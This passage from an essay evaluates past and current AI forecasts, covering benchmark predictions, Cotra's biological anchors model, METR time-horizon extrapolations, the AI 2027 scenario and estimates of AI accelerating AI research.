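| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

RE-Bench uses a scale on which 1 is a human expert's performance. On the other four benchmarks, the median forecasts were wrong by 10 points on average, compared with 30 for a forecast of no change. This is a clear sign of skill, which came partly from extrapolation. On Cybench, where the forecast was 20 points too low, respondents' written explanations suggest that some judged the tasks too hard instead of extending the trend. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores because they feared scrutiny.

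The same people did less well on risk ratings. They gave a 60 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for cybersecurity, 65 percent for model autonomy and 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three, so the forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50 percent every time. The outcomes also depended on how OpenAI would classify its own products.

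Median forecasts can be accurate even when individual forecasters are badly overconfident. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini (2025) asked readers 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, and had them give ranges they were 90 percent sure would contain the answer. On a question about AI's performance in programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and far apart that no possible result could fall inside more than half of them. Carlini could therefore show that respondents were overconfident before he knew any outcomes, and he found the same problem throughout the survey.

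*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scores 18 months of forecasts, including Benjamin Todd's own, against results available by October 2026. On a Forecasting Research Institute panel he joined in August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, a higher forecast than most. The best score was already 40 percent at the end of 2025 and reached 94 percent by September 2026. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro, Todd forecast 23 percent for the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53 percent by the end of 2025.

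Todd did better on METR's time horizon, which measures the tasks AI can complete by how long they take a skilled person. Most panellists expected AI to succeed 80 percent of the time on three-hour tasks by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Todd had forecast six hours, which still looked plausible in October.

The largest misses again concerned mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. That was almost exactly 30 years away, the interval in Platt's law. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Todd had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7 percent.

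### What the better forecasters did

According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Steinhardt's contest produced a similar ranking. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the best-calibrated forecasts came from Steinhardt and from Metaculus, which combines many people's predictions. Superforecasters on another platform, Hypermind, underestimated the most. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had improved, but superforecasters were still underestimating benchmark scores.

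Superforecasters' usual habits may explain this. Starting from base rates and expecting little change works well for most political questions, and it worked well on the tournament's climate questions, but it works badly for a benchmark on which scores double in a year. Metaculus is also less impressive on AI than on other subjects. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions in which Metaculus forecasts beat a simple base-rate formula on all subjects, but by a margin about 30 percent smaller on the 56 AI questions. Those questions may have been harder.

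Many respondents did not know the current state of AI. Participants in the 2022 survey gave future dates for events that had already happened, and some of Carlini's readers gave upper limits for programming that he thought models had probably already passed. People who start from an outdated score will usually forecast too low, even if they are right about the rate of progress.

Forecasters also need a suitable scale. Todd had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a benchmark represents about as much progress as one from 10 to 20 percent. Both rises roughly double the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), the first from 0.020 to 0.042 and the second from 0.11 to 0.25. A forecaster who extrapolates the trend in the odds expects scores to rise slowly near zero, rapidly in the middle and slowly again near 100 percent.

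Extrapolations of FrontierMath scores depended heavily on the starting point. The best score was 2 percent until OpenAI's o3 raised it to 24 percent in December 2024, and it reached 40.7 percent at the end of 2025. Repeating the growth in odds since o3 would have given 60 percent by the end of 2026, while repeating the growth since just before o3 would have given 96 percent. The second forecast was much closer to the actual result, but in December 2025 nobody could know whether o3 was part of the trend or a single jump. Todd faced the same choice between a faster trend that had begun in 2024 and the slower one before it, and often chose a number halfway between them.

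The evidence conflicts on whether the most optimistic people are the best forecasters. Todd found that AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that events they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. But AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades prominent predictions, had marked four of five settled forecasts as missed by August 2026. Three of the four came from company leaders, including the forecast by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI would write 90 percent of code. Part of the disagreement arises because a yes-or-no verdict treats a six-month delay the same as a 30-year one. The site also selects the "loudest" predictions, which are often the most extreme.

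Optimism would also have looked like skill in any period when AI advanced faster than most people expected. In the survey for 2025, respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were no more accurate than the rest. The scenario *AI 2027*, one of the most aggressive forecasts, predicted faster progress than occurred on most measures. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026), written by two of the scenario's authors, found that progress on its quantitative measures had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, later revised to about 75 percent.

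### From benchmarks to adoption and jobs

Forecasting a benchmark well does not guarantee a good forecast of how much people will use AI. The respondents who came so close on FrontierMath expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. Revenue had grown almost fivefold, so the outdated figure of $4.7 billion they started from explains only part of the error. Epoch AI calculates that threefold growth from the correct figure, $6.4 billion, would have given only about $19 billion.

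Some forecasts of AI revenue for 2026 were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of the year, but they passed $100 billion by July. *AI 2027* overestimated the pace of capability progress but underestimated revenue. It forecast $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd's median forecast for the leading companies at the end of the year was $225 billion, which he thinks may be too high.

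The share of work tasks done with AI's help is a more direct measure of adoption than revenue, which measures what customers spend. That share was 5.7 percent at the end of 2025, while most panellists had expected 4 percent. The surprise was much smaller than the ones in mathematics.

The impact on jobs has been smaller still. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on employment or GDP by late 2026, and they were right. Someone who correctly predicted 94 percent on FrontierMath and inferred that employment would collapse would have been wrong about employment. Epoch AI says one reason for the gap between benchmark scores and effects on jobs is that benchmark tasks tend to have clear goals and quick feedback, whereas real research can involve millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. A model can therefore beat the human baseline on RE-Bench without being able to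 do a researcher's job.

Respondents to the 2016 survey expected that by 2027, machines could drive a truck better and more cheaply than people. The forecast is still open, but Aurora's highway trucks make it partly right so far. Because it only predicts what machines will be able to do, the number of truck drivers could still rise even if it comes true in full.

### How much carries over to ten years

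Forecast errors grow as forecasts reach further ahead. Under the random-walk formula for technology costs, a forecaster with data on five past yearly changes has a standard error more than three times as large at ten years as at two. AI benchmarks may not follow that formula, but it gives some idea of how little accuracy at one or two years guarantees about longer forecasts. Carlini's respondents gave ranges that were too narrow for 2027, and they would need much wider ones for 2035.

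Benchmarks also seldom stay useful for ten years. Scores on FrontierMath rose from 2 percent to 94 percent in less than two years, so it can measure little further progress. A ten-year forecast has to concern something that will still be worth measuring, such as the work AI can do, the number of people who use it, or employment. The short-range record is weakest on those subjects.

Future forecasts may not err in the same direction either. Forecasters were too cautious about AI between 2021 and 2026, but the 2016 respondents were too optimistic about games and laundry, and RAND's experts in 1964 expected far too much from automation. Adjusting forecasts by a fixed amount to correct for past caution would help only if the next ten years resemble the last five. Combining many people's forecasts is a safer choice, since it helped in both the 2022 tournament and earlier experiments.

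Short-range accuracy has so far not shown whose long-range views deserve more trust. In the tournament, the correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero. The next questions resolve in 2030, eight years after the forecasts. They include labour force participation in OECD countries and the share of American GDP from software and information services, so they will test forecasts of economic impact as well as capability.

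## Models and scenarios that date transformative AI

The longest-range AI forecasts predict when machines will match people at nearly everything, or when transformative AI will arrive. Transformative AI is AI that would change the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. People have published such forecasts since the 1950s, and most of the early dates have passed. The dates from current methods are still in the future, but some of the methods' inputs and intermediate predictions can already be checked.

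### Seventy years of dates

Herbert Simon's 1960 forecast about routine work held up well, but in 1957 he had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took 40. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1959 that a useful artificial brain was about 20 years away. In 1962 he gave the date as 1978, and by 1970 he expected a machine more intelligent than any person in about 1994. His three forecasts were each 16 to 24 years ahead, and the predicted date moved 16 years later between 1962 and 1970.

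In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. They found little difference between the predictions of experts and non-experts, or between recent predictions and those that had already failed.

Muehlhauser (2016) gave a reason to distrust such patterns in a separate study of past AI forecasts. He sorted 65 forecasts from a collection that grew out of the same database. Of these, 23 came from one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012, and another 18 came from a close-knit group of futurists who had met through mailing lists in the 1990s. A cluster of forecasts at about 20 years may therefore reflect what a few groups believed at one time rather than a lasting habit among forecasters. The narrow sample also makes comparisons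 between experts and others less informative.

Muehlhauser agreed that early researchers were too optimistic, but placed the peak of their optimism between 1956 and 1973 and found that later writers had exaggerated it. Simon is often quoted as saying in 1960 that machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do" within 20 years. In the same passage, he expected people to keep their advantage in rough physical environments and face-to-face services. In 1970, Life magazine quoted the AI researcher Marvin Minsky as expecting human-level intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it. Most early AI papers gave no dates, so the published dates probably over-represent the optimists.

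A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists is less selective. Respondents estimated when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. About 27 percent said within 20 years, 32 percent said 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent said more than 50. No machine had matched adults in all areas by 2022, so about six in ten respondents were too early. Histories of AI hype seldom mention the others, whose forecasts were closer.

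Some critics at the time also gave good reasons for doubt. Muehlhauser judged the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 report for RAND largely correct about the AI methods of the day. In 1961, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a new kind of computer in which no single component had a function anyone could easily describe, which is a fair description of today's neural networks. But neither critic gave a date in his argument.

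### Biological anchors

The collection has only three forecasts of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992. All three extended the growth of computing power to the point where machines would match the brain. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, built a much more detailed forecast of this kind, known as biological anchors. In Mullins's terms it is a model, because it calculates a date from several linked quantities, but most of its inputs come from extrapolated trends.

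The model projects how much effective compute developers will be able to use to train an AI system. Effective compute is the product of how much they spend, how much computation a dollar buys, and how efficiently their algorithms use it.

The model then needs an estimate of how much computation transformative AI would require. Nobody knew, so Cotra took a weighted average of several guesses based on biology. Some started from the human brain and assumed that the AI would have to learn tasks lasting seconds, weeks or years. The highest, at about 10⁴⁵ operations, was an estimate of all the computation in animal brains over evolution. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, had used about 10²³. The forecast date is when the available computation reaches the requirement, and the median was in the early 2050s.

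In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander compared Cotra's inputs with what happened, drawing on a 2025 assessment of a similar model by Tom Davidson. Cotra had been close on spending and the price of computation, but she had expected algorithms to become only about 30 percent more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200 percent. As a result, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold.

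The table shows roughly how much each error mattered. It gives the time needed, at constant growth, to close the gap between GPT-3 and the requirement, which Alexander describes as about twelve orders of magnitude. Cotra's model is more complicated, so the differences between rows matter more than the dates the rows imply.

| Inputs | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to grow 10¹²-fold |
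|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 3.6× | 22 |
| Actual computation, Cotra's algorithmic progress | 4.7× | 18 |
| Cotra's computation, actual algorithmic progress | 8.3× | 13 |
| Both actual | 10.7× | 12 |

Correcting the rate of algorithmic progress alone removes most of the error. Cotra had acknowledged spending the least time on this input. Her main source was a study of six image-recognition models, which found that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 70 percent a year. She used a lower rate because she thought progress would be faster on narrow, well-defined problems than towards transformative AI. Using the study's rate unchanged would have given about 18 years in the table, so her adjustment caused a little under half of the error due to algorithms. The rest arose because the study measured progress on an easy task,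 and later research found much faster gains on harder ones.

Critics at the time noticed some of this. The blogger Nostalgebraist pointed out that the model looked complicated but depended on one or two inputs, including a rate of algorithmic progress based on a single paper. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than the model assumed. He also objected that it used single values for uncertain inputs, which made its range of dates too narrow. The model put the chance of AI arriving as early as many forecasters now expect at less than 10 percent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, rejected the whole approach because he expected a new kind of AI to make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander thinks that no such shift has happened, but that Yudkowsky was right to expect AI before 2050.

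A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure had largely fixed Cotra's answer in advance. If she had used a higher rate of algorithmic progress, the commenter argued, she might have changed other inputs until the date seemed reasonable again. Alexander answered that only one suitable study existed, so she had little freedom. The commenter replied that in 2022 Cotra moved her median to 2040 by changing about five other things. The charge is almost impossible to prove, but a model with many adjustable inputs does offer less protection against wishful or fashionable answers than a fixed rule such as Moore's law.

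With the corrected inputs, Davidson's model gives 2030. Many current forecasts agree, but that doesn't show they are accurate. Developments since 2020 have tested the estimates of how fast computation and algorithms improve, but nobody will be able to check the estimate of how much computation is enough until transformative AI exists.

### Extending the length of tasks

A newer method avoids the brain altogether. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long skilled people take to do various software tasks, then has AI models try the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it fits a logistic curve to each model's results, with success becoming less likely as tasks get longer. The curve can be written as

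*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs for the task, and *β* sets how quickly *p* falls as *t* grows. The model succeeds half the time when *t* equals *h*, which METR calls the 50 percent time horizon. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, *h* was 2 hours 17 minutes. A post in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives its 80 percent horizon as 25 minutes. The two horizons imply a *β* of about 0.8, and so about a 26 percent chance of success on a task that takes a person eight hours. These horizons measure a task's difficulty by how long a person needs, and AI usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster.

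Forecasters then extrapolate the horizon over time, as Moore's law does with costs. In March 2025, METR reported that the best model had a horizon of about 50 minutes and that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, the horizon would have reached 12 hours in June 2027. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, 16 months early. The Tauri Group's rule allowed an error of only eight months either way, so the forecast failed. The measurement is imprecise, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours, but the forecast would fail even if the true horizon were 5.3 hours.

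A forecast based on a shorter stretch of the record might have been more accurate. METR had noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, and *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put that year's doubling time at about 185 days. That doubling time would have moved the forecast date only to early 2027, while one of four months would have given June 2026, close enough to pass. As with rocket launches, the result depended on when the forecaster thought the current trend began. Greenblatt had also seen reasonable arguments for an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, which was far too soon.

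Cotra, who now works at METR, made a forecast from the same series in January 2026. The best horizon was then about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Her median forecast was 24 hours, with a 20 percent chance of more than about 40. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) raised her guess for the end of the year to over 100 hours. METR warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so nobody can properly score either figure.

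The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than the horizons' length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10 percent, while the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR (2026) timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the times for the rest. It also calculated that correcting for noise in task lengths might lower the best models' 50 percent horizons by about 30 percent, but it could not rule out reductions from zero to 60 percent.

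Equal steps on METR's scale may also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as those taking 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This easy stretch probably explains some of the growth before 2025, but it does not explain the faster growth since then, because the best model had already passed 30 minutes.

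METR gives three reasons why an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could do every job. The people it times are new to each project, the tasks come mostly from software, and a program can check the answers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the suite's November 2026 update, which added tasks that require more judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful.

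Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the trend with data on AI's performance in real work at OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent success, the METR-style estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. METR had not measured the models directly, so Naam inferred the METR-style figures from a broader index of AI capability.

Naam discusses the objection that some real tasks may be impossible. This matters a great deal at an 80 percent success threshold, because if a fifth of all requests were impossible or hopelessly vague, even a perfect worker could not succeed more than 80 percent of the time, however short the tasks were. The gap of 33 to 41 times may therefore overstate how much worse AI is at real work, but it is too large to ignore.

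It is also unclear how to turn a horizon into a date for any other milestone. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used METR's horizon series to predict when AI would be good enough at coding that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that nobody knows what horizon this requires, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

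### Two dated scenarios

Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project, is best known for scenarios in the tradition of Kahn and Wiener but with more specific dates. He published "What 2026 Looks Like" in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander wrote that someone who overlooked its date could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years. Alexander helped with the sequel, *AI 2027*, and his assessment is an overall impression, which is much weaker evidence than a count of hits and misses.

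*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is easier to score because it contains many numbers. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that overall progress was running at 65 percent, and later 75 percent, of the predicted pace, and they also reported results for individual measures. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5 percent, about a fifth of the expected gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue came to about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion by October 2025, four months later than predicted. The scenario also correctly predicted that AI agents for everyday errands would appear in 2025 but struggle to attract users.

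The score for time horizons depends on which curve is used. Progress was 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the group's model, but 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group had published, which contained an error. When GPT-5 was released with a 25-minute horizon at 80 percent success, a commenter on tdo's post noted that the published curve showed four hours by the end of 2025. The best model passed three hours in April 2026, so the published curve was months too early.

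Even the overall estimate depends on the averaging method. Grouping predictions by category gives 58 to 66 percent of the predicted pace, while averaging the individual predictions gives 75 percent and taking their median gives 84 percent. The authors scored their own predictions, although they published the underlying data. The predictions scored so far cover the least dramatic part of the scenario. They do not yet include its main event, a rapid progression in 2027 from automated coding to superintelligence.

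### The spread of current dates

Kokotajlo has changed his own dates repeatedly. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. The group made a bigger change in November 2026. The table lists its new forecasts with two others from 2026, one from a Forecasting Research Institute panel and one from the researcher Ege Erdil, who gave his in a debate.

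| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November | A company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human team without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Erdil, November | An intelligence explosion yields AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil, November | Full automation | Median 2040 |
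| Forecasting Research Institute panel, April–May | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Medians 2050 (experts) and 2047 (superforecasters) |

The dates differ partly because the forecasts define transformative AI differently. A company could replace its AI researchers long before machines did all the world's work, so 2027 and 2040 can both be right. On the most similar milestones, the AI Futures Project gives 35 to 65 percent before 2028 and Erdil gives about 20 percent before 2029. They still disagree substantially, but much less than the 13-year gap between their headline dates suggests.

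They explain very little of the gap with the panel. AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks would also beat nearly all professionals in non-physical work, so the AI Futures Project's second milestone is, if anything, harder than the panel's. Yet the project gives roughly even odds of reaching it about two decades before the panel's medians. The conditions attached to the forecasts do not explain the gap either. The panel's dates assume that the milestone is reached this century, which makes them earlier and so narrows the gap. The AI Futures Project assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, which could account for some of the difference only if panel members thought a long slowdown likely.

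The panel answered about six months earlier, before the evidence that most influenced the AI Futures Project. METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. They calculated that this was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although in February they had judged AI's help with software research to be behind it.

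The estimate is too uncertain to justify such a large revision on its own. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the overall acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. If AI accounts for 80 percent of a 1.4-fold acceleration, it contributes a factor of about 1.4^0.8, or 1.3. Most of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

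Lifland and colleagues used several methods to turn the estimate into a date. Most simple extrapolations gave the second half of 2027, and one based on staff reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. The extrapolations rely on overlapping data, mostly from one company, so they do not independently confirm each other. The group's main model gave a median of February 2027, but only after the researchers discarded the runs that did not match the new estimate. In August, even the model's most aggressive version had given less than a 4 percent chance of that much acceleration by November. The revised date therefore depends on unusual runs of a model that had just made a large error, and the researchers have not established why it was wrong.

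### The step no record has tested

The forecasts for 2027 depend on AI speeding up its own development. A simple example shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose the remaining research would take ten years at the historical pace. If AI makes progress 1.2 times as fast and bottlenecks prevent any further gain, it takes just over eight years. At a constant 1.7 times, it takes about six. If the speed starts at 1.7 times and doubles every year, the work completed after *t* years, measured in years of normal progress, is

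1.7 × (2^*t* − 1) / ln 2

This reaches ten after about 2.3 years. The same measured acceleration is compatible with both of the last two cases, which differ by about three and a half years. When Davidson included this kind of feedback in the biological-anchors model, its median moved from 2053 to 2043.

Hindcasts of technology costs do not show which case is more realistic, because they cover technologies such as solar panels, which became cheaper as factories made more of them but did not help design their successors. The METR assessment measured the feedback directly at one company over a short period, and Lorica reports that it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration within a year. This does not show whether progress would keep accelerating long enough to reach the later milestones.

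A forecaster also has to estimate how automated research would affect the whole economy. Past cases offer some guidance about adoption, but none involves a technology that could improve itself and do most cognitive work. The available evidence is mixed, since AI companies' revenue has grown faster than most people forecast but employment has barely changed. Judgement-heavy tasks may limit AI's use in many jobs, or faster research may enable AI to do them next.

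Good wrote in 1959 that a sufficiently good machine could design a better one and cause an "explosion". His dates failed because nobody had built the first machine by 1978 or 1994. This is a good reason to distrust confident dates, but it isn't evidence of how fast progress would be once such a machine existed.
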